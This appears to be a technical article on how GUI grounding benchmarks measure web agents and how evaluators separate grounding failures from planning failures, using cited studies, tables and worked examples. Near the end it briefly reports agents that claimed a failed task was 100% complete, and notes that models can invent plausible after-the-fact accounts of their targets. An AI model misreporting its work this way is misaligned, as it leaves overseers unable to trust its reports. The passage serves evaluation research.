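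The most relevant published figures for a web agent are therefore the web scores in ScreenSpot-V2, which many papers report separately for text and icons. JEDI-7B, for example, located 94.4% of web text targets but only 84.2% of web icons and widgets.

### Differences that an easy test hides

Tian and colleagues ran 16 models on all four tests. Five of them show how much the choice of test matters:

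| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Decisions-2B | 77.0% | 79.2% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| GUI-Decisions-31B | 86.6% | 88.7% | 12.0% | 33.9% |
| Seg2Click-4B | 91.6% | 93.3% | 50.2% | 55.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 90.7% | 93.2% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 93.3% | 96.2% | 72.0% | 78.2% |

GUI-Decisions-2B finds more than three quarters of the targets on ScreenSpot but one in seven on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro. The larger GUI-Decisions model trails UI-Venus-2-9B by seven points on ScreenSpot and by 60 on ScreenSpot-Pro. Seg2Click and GUI-Owl are less than a point apart on ScreenSpot and 16 points apart on ScreenSpot-Pro, where their order is reversed.

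Image size explains part of this. GUI-Decisions-2B accepts images of about one million pixels, while an average ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot has 5.6 million, so each side shrinks to about 42% of its length. A 30-pixel icon becomes 13 pixels wide. The airline page, at 1.3 million pixels, would shrink only to 88%, so the 14% score is a poor predictor of accuracy on that page. But the model scored 28.2% on OSWorld-G, whose screenshots are only slightly larger than the airline page, so it seems to have trouble with harder targets as well as with large images.

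### PointerBench by type of target

PointerBench has three parts, each with 500 items. A program generated the spreadsheets and text documents in the first two, so the exact position of every cell border and letter is known. The third part shows generated interfaces for 100 professional applications, with five items for each.

Most items require a point as the answer, but 134 items in the text part require a bounding box, for example around a phrase or an invoice field. The box must cover at least 90% of the target, and at least 70% of the box must lie on the target. The second condition stops a model from passing by drawing a box around the whole page.

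| Model | Spreadsheets | Professional software | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 82.4% | 69.6% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 81.2% | 63.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 82.0% | 53.4% | 77.7% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2% | 73.6% | 25.8% | 54.5% |

These are results from October 2026, and the 37 general models tested include none from OpenAI's GPT-6 family.

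Fable 5 found every spreadsheet cell and header but only 91.4% of the edges, which are a few pixels wide. In professional software, it found 92.9% of text targets, 85.9% of other controls and 71.1% of icons. The text documents produced the widest spread:

| Target in the text part | Items | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 112 | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Text in a control | 17 | 82.4% | 82.4% | 100% |
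| Punctuation mark | 23 | 78.3% | 39.1% | 56.5% |
| Single character | 27 | 70.4% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| Cursor position | 187 | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% |
| Box around a region | 134 | 56.0% | 50.7% | 30.6% |

The median target in the text part covers about 225 pixels (a 15-by-15 square), compared with about 1,000 pixels in the professional software part. In more than a third of the text items, the model must locate where to place a text cursor, which agents need to do when editing a document but rarely when booking a flight. For most web agents, the professional software score is probably the closest match for their work, although none of the three parts tests ordinary websites.

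The scoring rule also lowers some models' text scores. UI-Venus-2-9B returns only points, so it automatically fails all 134 box items, which an agent that only clicks would never need. Without those items, its 129 correct answers would give it 35% instead of 25.8%, still far below the leading general models.

### How many items a ranking needs

A score on a few hundred items is an estimate of how the model would do on all items of that kind. If p is the score and n is the number of items, the usual 95% margin is

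margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 82% on 500 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), or 3.4 points either way. On professional software, Fable 5 got 412 items right, GPT-5.6 Sol 410 and Opus 5 406. The first and third are only six items, or 1.2 points, apart, so the scores are too close to rank the three models. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 5,700 items.

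A more sensitive comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same items. If b is the number that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second got right, then

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Sacco and colleagues give the counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning off and with low reasoning. Of the 1,500 items, the model got 49 right only with reasoning off and 22 right only with low reasoning. The difference is 1.8 points, with a margin of 1.1, so low reasoning probably makes this model slightly worse, even though the separate margins for the two scores, each over two points, would overlap. Anyone publishing a grounding score should therefore release the result for every item.

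These formulas treat the items as independent, but ScreenSpot has about two instructions per screenshot. One confusing screenshot can make a model miss two items, so the true margin may be somewhat wider.

A newly trained model's score also depends partly on chance during training. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model three times, changing only the random seed, and its ScreenSpot-V2 score varied by up to 2.6 points. They were comparing two training rewards, and the first was significantly better with one seed, while the second was significantly better with another.

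Yet published gains are often smaller than that. Yuan and colleagues collected 58 comparisons between a new grounding model and the strongest earlier model of its size, and the median gap was 1.15 points. None of the papers they reviewed reported how much ScreenSpot-V2 scores varied between training runs.

### Wrong boxes and correct clicks outside them

More items don't help if the answer key is wrong. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) describes a check in which trained annotators reviewed 500 items from each of six grounding tests without knowing which test an item came from. Badly placed boxes were the most common fault in every test. Other items had an instruction that fitted several elements but a box around only one. *VenusBench-GD* also cites an estimate that 23.3% of samples in existing grounding datasets have some annotation problem.

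Even when the target box is well placed, a click outside it can still carry out the instruction. Yuan and colleagues reviewed a sample of rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-V2 and found that 14.4% of those on web screenshots would have carried out the instruction, compared with about 1% on phone and desktop screenshots.

Duplicate links show the problem most clearly. On a code-hosting site, 193 instructions each matched several elements that did the same thing. Three strong models scored between 28.5% and 35.2% on these instructions when only the marked copy counted as correct, and between 90.7% and 100% when any copy did.

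This fault affects some models more than others. For the three strongest models in the ScreenSpot-V2 review, about a fifth of the rejected clicks were correct, compared with 2.9% for the small models. Correcting for the fault raised scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points and reduced UI-Venus-1.5-8B's lead over GTA1-7B from 2.9 points to 1.7.

### Misses that cost more than others

Zhang and colleagues point out that click accuracy counts a harmless miss the same as a harmful one. Two models with 95% accuracy could therefore pose very different risks.

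A builder can learn more from the same test by recording what each wrong click hit. Three categories would be enough: blank space, an element whose effect is easy to undo, and an element that buys, sends or deletes something. The test should include enough screens with an element of the third kind near the target to make that count meaningful. If only ten of 500 screenshots have a "Buy now" button, a model that wrongly clicks it on three of them loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

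### Instructions unlike the agent's own

Instructions in these tests tend to name or describe the target closely. *GUI-Actor* quotes "the new project button" and "switch to weekly view in the calendar" as typical. An agent's own descriptions may be vaguer or refer to the target's purpose instead of its name.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this can lower accuracy. They had a language model rewrite instructions as tasks a user might give, so that 'Click the link "1.25.0"' became "Go to the admin configuration page". Accuracy under the ordinary box rule fell by 10 to 16 points. They read 100 of the rewrites and found 10 clearly unfit, so some of that drop came from bad rewrites.

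Xie and colleagues reworded every OSWorld-G instruction so that following it required no knowledge of the software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. Most models did better with the reworded instructions. A planner that describes what the target looks like can therefore make grounding easier than it is in the original test.

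The safest source of instructions is the agent's own logs. A builder can take descriptions from them, discard any descriptions of the wrong target, and mark the right elements on the saved screenshots.

### Grounding scores and completed tasks

Large gains in grounding seem to help agents complete tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 2,800 demonstrations of simple web tasks: SeeClick, which had already had extra grounding training, and the model it was built from. SeeClick scored 53.4% on ScreenSpot and completed 67.0% of the web tasks, while the original model scored 5.2% and completed 48.4%. Among several versions of SeeClick saved during its training, those with higher ScreenSpot scores also did better on three sets of agent tasks. This second result is weaker evidence because longer training may have improved other skills too.

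Xie and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the planner and changed the grounding model. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks when it chose its own click points, 22.4% when JEDI-3B supplied them, and 22.7% when JEDI-7B did. The larger JEDI model scored 3.2 points higher on OSWorld-G, but the 0.3-point gain in completed tasks is within the variation between runs. Allowing the agent 100 steps instead of 15 raised the result with JEDI-7B to 27.0%, a much larger gain. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger planner might make better use of accurate clicks.

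When two agents also use different planners, the one with the higher grounding score may complete fewer tasks. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scores 72.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without zooming, compared with 65.3% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro. On a revised version of OSWorld, which measures task completion, GUI-Owl scores 56.5% and Seed 78.8%. Seed also does better on two other grounding tests, ScreenSpot-V2 and the reworded OSWorld-G, and the two agents score almost the same on ScreenSpot-Pro when they can zoom.

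## Telling grounding failures from planning failures

Researchers have used two methods to find the cause of web agents' failures. An oracle experiment replaces the output of one part of the agent with a known-correct answer and measures how much the results improve. Failure attribution means reading the logs of failed runs and assigning a cause to each one. Researchers disagree about whether planning or grounding causes more failures, largely because they measured different things.

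### When people do the grounding

Zheng and colleagues had a person do the grounding in SeeAct. GPT-4V still described its next action from the screenshot, and the person then found the element it described. The person followed the description even when the action was a bad idea, so the remaining failures should come mostly from planning.

On 90 live tasks, SeeAct completed 37.8% with its own grounding and 51.1% with a person's, or 34 tasks and 46. The share of failures that better grounding would fix is

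grounding's share = (success with correct grounding − ordinary success) / (1 − ordinary success)

which here is (46 − 34) / (90 − 34), or 21%. The other 44 tasks failed even though a person had found the elements. The paper's title calls GPT-4V a generalist web agent "if grounded", but by this measure most of the failed tasks had some other problem.

The sample is also small. If the two results came from separate sets of 90 tasks, the margin of error on the 13-point difference would be about 14 points. Both results came from the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would give a narrower margin.

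Grounding looks more important on single steps from saved pages. This table compares SeeAct's best format, the text list, with a person's grounding on 30 tasks of each kind:

| | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right with the text list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Steps right when a person finds the element | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |
| Grounding's share of failed steps | 37% | 48% | 35% |

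One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can notice and correct a wrong click on a live site, but not on a saved page.

### When people supply the plan

Shlomov and colleagues instead removed the planning by naming the target at each step. GPT-4o then found the right element on 703 of 777 steps (90.4%). They attribute about half of the remaining errors to the dataset, which includes instructions as vague as "Click on 5".

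Shlomov and colleagues then took the 703 steps where the agent had found the right element when given its name, and reran them with only the overall goal and the agent's past actions. At best, the agent chose the recorded element 49.1% of the time, or 51.7% if a model first wrote a short plan for the whole task. Shlomov and colleagues attribute the drop to planning because the agent could already find these elements by name.

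They also made the choice easier, by shortening the list of elements while making sure that it contained the target:

| Elements in the list | Right element chosen |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86.1% |
| 5 | 75.3% |
| 10 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 63.7% |
| 30 | 62.3% |
| 50 | 57.8% |

Guessing between two elements would score 50%. Shlomov and colleagues consider 86% low for such an easy choice. They conclude that planning is the main bottleneck and that better grounding alone will help little.

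The table also shows that the agent's 49.1% score depends on more than planning. The agent chose from a ranked list of 30 elements that sometimes lacked the target. When a list of the same length always included the target, the agent scored 62.3%, so about 13 points of the loss came from the program that made the list.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, the researchers also supplied plans, but much less detailed ones. They used 104 tasks on live websites, for which experts had marked the points that any successful run must pass through. They turned these points into plans averaging three subgoals, such as going to the ticket store section for a particular theme park. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano then had to carry out each plan.

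It completed 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. The researchers conclude that execution, meaning everything that happens after the agent has its subgoals, is the dominant bottleneck. (gpt-5-nano also judged whether each task had succeeded. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 43.)

Execution in this sense covers far more than finding elements. Carrying out a human plan took an average of 7.1 actions, more than two per subgoal, and the agent had to work out those actions itself. It could also go directly to a web address or run a Google search. About one in six of gpt-5-nano's actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use. When it went directly to an address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time, which is not a grounding error.

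### Accuracy at each stage

An evaluator can also leave the agent intact and check its intermediate outputs. Röder and colleagues did this with their rebuilt SeeAct on 90 Mind2Web tasks comprising 490 steps. The model lists up to five relevant elements, describes the next action, and then matches that description to an element. Because it handles each section of the page separately, the agent then has to pick one of several proposals. The original SeeAct took the first usable one, and Röder and colleagues also tried having a model choose.

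| Model | Target among the listed elements | Right target described | Right element, operation and value | Final action, first proposal | Final action, chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 70.2% | 62.9% | 48.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 56.2% | 52.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.5% | 56.6% | 52.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 56.6% | 49.3% | 24.1% | 36.5% |
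| GPT-4o mini | 61.3% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 28.8% | 33.9% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 61.5% | 54.2% | 49.9% | 18.0% | 26.5% |

The grounding column counts only the page section that contains the target, while the last two columns cover the whole page.

The largest source of error comes before grounding starts, since even GPT-4o described the wrong target about 30% of the time. The next largest usually comes at the end, when the agent picks among its proposals. Matching a description to an element causes fewer errors. If correct matches nearly always follow correct descriptions, GPT-4o matched 62.9/70.2, or 90%, of its correct descriptions, and the other models matched 87% to 94%. These ratios are approximate, partly because a small classifier picked the element each description referred to, and it was right on only 86% of its test examples. Still, they are close to the 90.4% that Shlomov and colleagues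 measured in a different way.

These results also suggest why grounding looked so much worse in the original SeeAct. Its scores with the text list were only 50% to 68% of its scores when a person did the grounding. But a person who matches the description to an element on the page is also unaffected by gaps in the candidate list and never has to choose among proposals from different groups of elements. In the rebuilt agent, the same ratio for GPT-4o falls from 90% to 70% when the final choice is included and the agent takes the first proposal. So a good part of SeeAct's grounding loss may have come from the way it divided up the page.

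### Sorting failures by hand

UGround's developers sampled 60 failures from each part of three benchmarks (ScreenSpot, the phone benchmark AndroidControl, and Mind2Web), read them, and assigned the causes themselves. They counted a planning error if the planner had described the wrong element, and a grounding error if the description was right but the coordinates missed.

Planning errors were the main cause of failure on all three benchmarks. Most often, the planner clearly described the wrong element. It also described elements that didn't exist, or wrote descriptions too vague for a person to follow. Grounding errors made up a considerable share only on ScreenSpot's phone and desktop screens, where many icons have a meaning specific to one app. For instance, a stylised dollar sign stands for the payment app Zelle.

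Counting vague descriptions as planning errors makes the grounding model look better. A developer could reasonably count them as failures in the handover between the two models instead.

Röder and colleagues sorted the errors from one run of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 168 steps. Their percentages correspond to 79 errors:

| Cause | Share | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable action that differs from the recorded one | 39.2% | 31 |
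| Filters used in a different order | 11.4% | 9 |
| Faulty reasoning about the task or page | 21.5% | 17 |
| Elements the agent couldn't tell apart | 20.3% | 16 |
| Faults in the dataset | 7.6% | 6 |

In one example of a reasonable alternative, the task was to buy Nike shoes, and the agent opened the Nike brand page while the recorded user had opened the "Shoes" category. Without the 40 alternatives and the faults in the dataset, 33 real errors remain, split almost evenly between faulty reasoning and confusion between look-alike elements. An evaluator who trusted the answer key would probably have counted the alternatives as planning errors and concluded that planning was by far the larger problem.

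### Why the verdicts conflict

The 90.4% from Shlomov and colleagues is a share of steps, while the 36.4% from *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* is a share of tasks, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a task takes seven actions, each must succeed, and the errors are independent. An agent that gets 90.4% of its actions right would then complete 0.904⁷, or 49%, of its tasks, and a task success rate of 36.4% would correspond to about 87% per action. The per-action rates are only a few points apart, though one team calls its result near-perfect and the other calls its result a bottleneck. The two figures still don't measure the same thing, because the agents, pages and tasks were all different and an agent on a live site can recover from some mistakes.

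The boundary between planning and grounding also moves with how specific the intended action is. On the airline page, an evaluator could give the agent any of these instructions:

- "Find a one-way flight from Boston to Denver on 12 June."
- "Run the flight search."
- "Press the button that starts the flight search."
- "Click the Search button in the flight form."

Suppose the agent clicks the header's Search button each time. After the last instruction, this is clearly a grounding failure. After "Run the flight search", the agent had to decide which control runs it, so an evaluator could attribute the error to either planning or grounding. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* gave agents subgoals at about this level of detail and counted any later error as an execution failure. Shlomov and colleagues gave the exact name of the element, which an agent's own planner often fails to provide.

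They also kept only 777 of about 1,000 steps, leaving out those where the page held a duplicate of the target or the target had no usable name. If all the discarded steps counted as failures, the grounding score would be about 70%. The real score on the full sample would be somewhat higher, since an agent sometimes picks the right duplicate by luck or from context. But look-alike elements were one of the two main causes of the errors that Röder and colleagues sorted, so leaving them out makes grounding seem easier than it is.

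*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tested three small, inexpensive models that read each page as text. Without a screenshot, a model has to work out from the page's code, for example, that one Search button sits beside a date field. The result is reasonable evidence about agents of that kind, but it doesn't establish what limits a large model that is given screenshots.

Tests on saved pages introduce another bias, because most of them accept only the recorded action. Zheng and colleagues found that this can reverse a ranking. FLAN-T5-XL, a small model trained on Mind2Web, got 53.5% of steps right on new tasks, compared with 32.3% for GPT-4. On live websites, GPT-4 completed 13.3% of tasks and FLAN-T5-XL 8.9%. The trained model had probably learned to imitate the people who recorded the data, which helps only when the test compares its actions with theirs. When a person did the grounding,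 SeeAct completed 13.3% of the 90 tasks on saved pages and 51.1% on live ones.

This bias mostly inflates planning errors, because a sensible alternative looks like a wrong decision. It may also explain part of the 86% in the two-element test. If a shopper needs to filter shoes by colour and size, and the list offers both filters, only the one the recorded user clicked first counts as right.

Finally, oracle experiments handle tasks with two problems badly. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 40. Ten of the others fail only because of grounding, 20 only because of planning, and 30 because of both:

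| What the researcher corrects | Tasks completed | Share of the 60 failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | – |
| Grounding | 50 | 17% |
| Planning | 60 | 33% |
| Both | 100 | 100% |

Correcting only the grounding leaves 50 failures, and correcting only the planning leaves 40, so someone who runs just one of these experiments may conclude that the uncorrected part is the real problem. Half of the failures need both corrections, which neither experiment alone can show. A builder who has the resources should run both experiments on the same tasks and keep the result for each task.

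### Newer agents

Attribution studies from 2026 vary even more widely. For the category closest to grounding, they report shares from 3% to 90%.

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* tested GPT-5.4 mini, which clicked by coordinates, and used another model to label its failures. Grounding errors appeared in 70.0% of 50 tasks from the browser benchmark WebForge, but in only 27.5% of 316 desktop tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to crowded web pages with many small targets. The agent completed only one of the 50 web tasks, so nearly all of them could receive a failure label. Because a run could last 50 actions and a task could receive several labels, a grounding label doesn't mean that grounding was the only problem. Of the desktop tasks, 82.6% were labelled as misunderstanding the goal or the next step.

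The same experiment shows why it is useful to measure grounding separately. When the researchers added full screenshots of past runs to the agent's input, its success rate on the desktop tasks rose from 18.3% to 20.4%, but the share of tasks with grounding errors also rose, from 27.5% to 36.1%. The success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in grounding errors. Cropping the stored screenshots to the relevant area and showing them more selectively reduced the share with grounding errors to 22.5% and raised the success rate to 27.2%.

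For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review 102 failed runs of GPT-5.5, which chose elements by number from simplified page code. The reviewers gave each run one main label for its first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing. The agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new in 32 runs, ran out of steps before reaching the right page in 13, and answered too early in another 13.

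None of their categories is called grounding, but three could contain it:

- an action that the browser couldn't carry out (9 runs)
- a wrong value or item (6 runs)
- a click that changed nothing (4 runs)

That makes 19 runs, or 19%, but the true share of grounding failures in these categories is probably lower. An invalid action may only contain a misspelled command, and a wrong item may be the one the agent meant to choose. But other categories, such as the eight runs with an incomplete form, could also include misclicks.

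*ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on tasks for older adults, reports the lowest share. Of 63 failed runs by the agent AutoGLM, two (3.2%) failed mainly because of what the paper calls visual or action execution. The paper attributes 57.1% to misjudging what the user wanted or what the agent could do, and 33.3% to errors in planning and tracking progress. The users' requests were often underspecified, so the agent had many chances to fail before the accuracy of its taps mattered.

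*EgoUseBench* (2026) attributes the highest share of failures to grounding, 90.2% in one of its three settings, but it uses the term differently. Its "context grounding" means matching a user's description, or something the user has seen, to a suitable item on a website. Working out which product the user means is part of deciding what to do, and an agent can get it wrong and still click exactly where it intended.

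| Study | Agent | Closest category to mis-grounding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoUseBench* | Several models, computer-use setting | Matching a description to an item on the site | 90.2% of failures |
| *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* | GPT-5.4 mini, web tasks | Right target, but the click missed | 70.0% of all tasks |
| *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* | GPT-5.4 mini, desktop tasks | Right target, but the click missed | 27.5% of all tasks |
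| Gan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, web tasks | Invalid action, wrong item, or click without effect | Up to about 19% of failures |
| *ElderBench* | AutoGLM, phone tasks | Visual or action execution | 3.2% of failures |

These percentages can't be compared directly. Before using one, a reader needs to know whether it is a share of tasks or of failures, whether a run could have several labels, and which mistakes the category includes. *OSReward* (2026), for example, has no separate category for grounding. It counts wrong coordinates and wrong keystrokes as "action errors", and misread screens and imagined elements as "perception errors". Missing the flight form's button by ten pixels is therefore an action error, while mistaking the header's button for the flight form's is probably a perception error, although both are mis-grounding in the sense used here.

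### Judging a failed step

Anyone diagnosing a failed run should first check that it really failed. In the setting that Gan and colleagues studied most closely, the automatic evaluator marked 114 runs as failures, but people found that 12 of them had completed the task. Across four settings, the evaluator missed 47 successes, many of them correct answers in an unexpected format. *WebNavigator* (2026) attributes 19.8% of its agent's failures on WebArena to faulty answer keys or unexpected behaviour by the test websites.

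The evaluator then finds the first consequential error and answers five questions about that step:

| Question | Where to look | Likely cause if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the intended element a valid next step? | The task, the page and the agent's description | Planning |
| Did the description single that element out? | The description and screenshot, shown to a person who hasn't seen the agent's answer | Vague description |
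| Was the element available to choose? | The candidate list, or the screenshot if the agent uses coordinates | Missing target |
| Did the output point to it? | The number looked up in the saved list, or the click point drawn on the screenshot | Mis-grounding |
| Did the click register? | The page before and after, and any error message | Browser, timing or the wrong kind of action |

A step should count as valid if it is part of any sensible route to the goal, whether or not it matches a recorded demonstration. The evaluator should also judge the step by what the agent could know at the time. Opening a menu to see what it contains is reasonable even if the menu turns out to be useless.

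A target missing from the candidate list or the visible screen should have its own error label, because the remedy is a better list or a scroll rather than a better model. Studies classify these cases differently. They count as grounding failures in SeeAct, because a person doing the grounding corrected them. In the goal-only test by Shlomov and colleagues, they lowered the score that the researchers attribute to planning.

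The last question helps identify failures that neither planning nor aim explains. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* prints the log of an agent looking for deals at a theme park. The agent opened a menu called "Select a Park" and tried to select "Great Escape Park", but the program reported that the selection had failed. The agent tried that selection three times in all. The menu may not have been a standard dropdown list, in which case an ordinary click on the option might have worked. Repeating the failed action would then be a separate planning error.

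Some evidence is more reliable than the rest. Gan and colleagues relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots from before and after the action, the program's report of what it executed, the final answer and, last, the agent's own notes. An agent's description is useful evidence of what it meant to click, but not of what happened when it clicked, since in seven of the 102 failed runs the agent reported that the task was 100% complete.

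An evaluator should answer all five questions even after a "no", because an agent can choose a bad target and then miss it. Stopping at the first question would record only the planning error. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) found such overlaps in the failures of eight models. An agent may search repeatedly for the wrong item, run out of actions and leave a required step undone. *Plover* (2026) studied failures that users could repair and found four cases in which an agent drifted off course after a planning error.

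The labelling instructions in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of phone agents, are a useful model. They include a category for planning and grounding together, and others for faults in the agent's software, faults in the app or evaluator, and cases with too little evidence. The labeller rates each possible cause from 0 (absent) to 3 (dominant) and must cite a step or screenshot.

If the agent wrote no description of its target, the evaluator can rerun the step several times from the saved page, telling the agent exactly which element to click. If the agent clicks it every time, the original failure probably came from planning. If it still misses, its grounding is at fault, though its planning may also have been wrong. Asking the model afterwards which element it was targeting gives weaker evidence, because it can make up a plausible answer.

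### Three failed steps

On the airline page, the agent writes "Click 12 June in the left-hand month" and outputs click(800, 480). The square for 12 June begins at x = 810, so the click lands on 11 June, and the date field then reads "11 June". This is mis-grounding, because the agent intended a valid step and described it clearly, the target was visible, and the browser registered the click, but the coordinates were wrong. If the agent goes on to report flights for 12 June, it has also failed to check the date field, but that later mistake followed from the misclick.

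Gan and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to produce a February sales report. It found the right reporting period and entered the dates, then stopped without running the report. Every click may have landed where the agent intended. This is a planning failure, which a better grounding model wouldn't have fixed, because the agent stopped too early.

The agent that clicked a "Safety" button when it needed the filter for the Safety department is harder to judge. The verdict depends on what it wrote before the click:

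| Description | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Select Safety in the department filter" | Mis-grounding, if the filter was available |
| "Open the Safety page to find that department" | Planning |
| "Click Safety" | Unclear, because the words fit both elements |

Different methods would classify the "Click Safety" failure differently. UGround's developers would probably call it a planning error because the description is too vague. A person doing the grounding for SeeAct might guess from the task that the agent meant the filter, which would make it a grounding error. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* lists this case among its execution failures.

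The evaluator can rerun the step with "Select Safety in the department filter". If the agent succeeds, the easiest fix is to make it write fuller descriptions. If it fails, it needs better grounding or a list that shows which part of the page each element belongs to. If a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator should label the failure "unclear". *WebArena-Pro* has a similar case, in which an agent set a category filter to "Gadget" instead of "Electronics". The agent may have treated the two as equivalent or picked the wrong entry from the menu.

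### Agreement between annotators

Two careful people can disagree about a case like "Safety", so an attribution study should have at least two people label some of the same failures independently. The raw share of matching labels can look better than it is if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people label 100 failed steps as planning or grounding, each chooses "planning" 80% of the time, and they agree on 85 steps. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the steps by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.85.

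Annotators can agree more when the definitions are clear. In *AgentRx* (2026), three people independently labelled the critical failure in each of 30 agent runs, and their average kappa was between 0.8 and 1, a range often called near-perfect agreement. But the categories, such as an invalid tool call or a departure from the plan, differ from planning and grounding, so the result may not carry over. Labelling was also slow, taking 62.5 hours for 170 runs, or about 22 minutes each.

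Agreement also depends on the kind of failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of research agents, found that labels were easier to settle when a failure left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicted the report, than when annotators had to judge the quality of the agent's thinking. The same is probably true for web agents. Annotators can calculate whether a click point was inside a box, but they may disagree about whether opening the Nike page was a sensible way to look for shoes. It would therefore help to report agreement separately for each of the five questions.

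A model can do much of the labelling if people check a sample. *EgoUseBench* used GPT-6 Luna to analyse 604 failed runs and sent the cases without a definite verdict to a human reviewer. This leaves errors in the definite verdicts unchecked, so a builder should also review some of those.

Labelling more failures also makes the estimated share of grounding errors more precise. If 30% of 60 failures are grounding errors, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. A builder who labels 60 failures before a change and 60 after it could see the share of grounding errors fall from 30% to 20% by chance.
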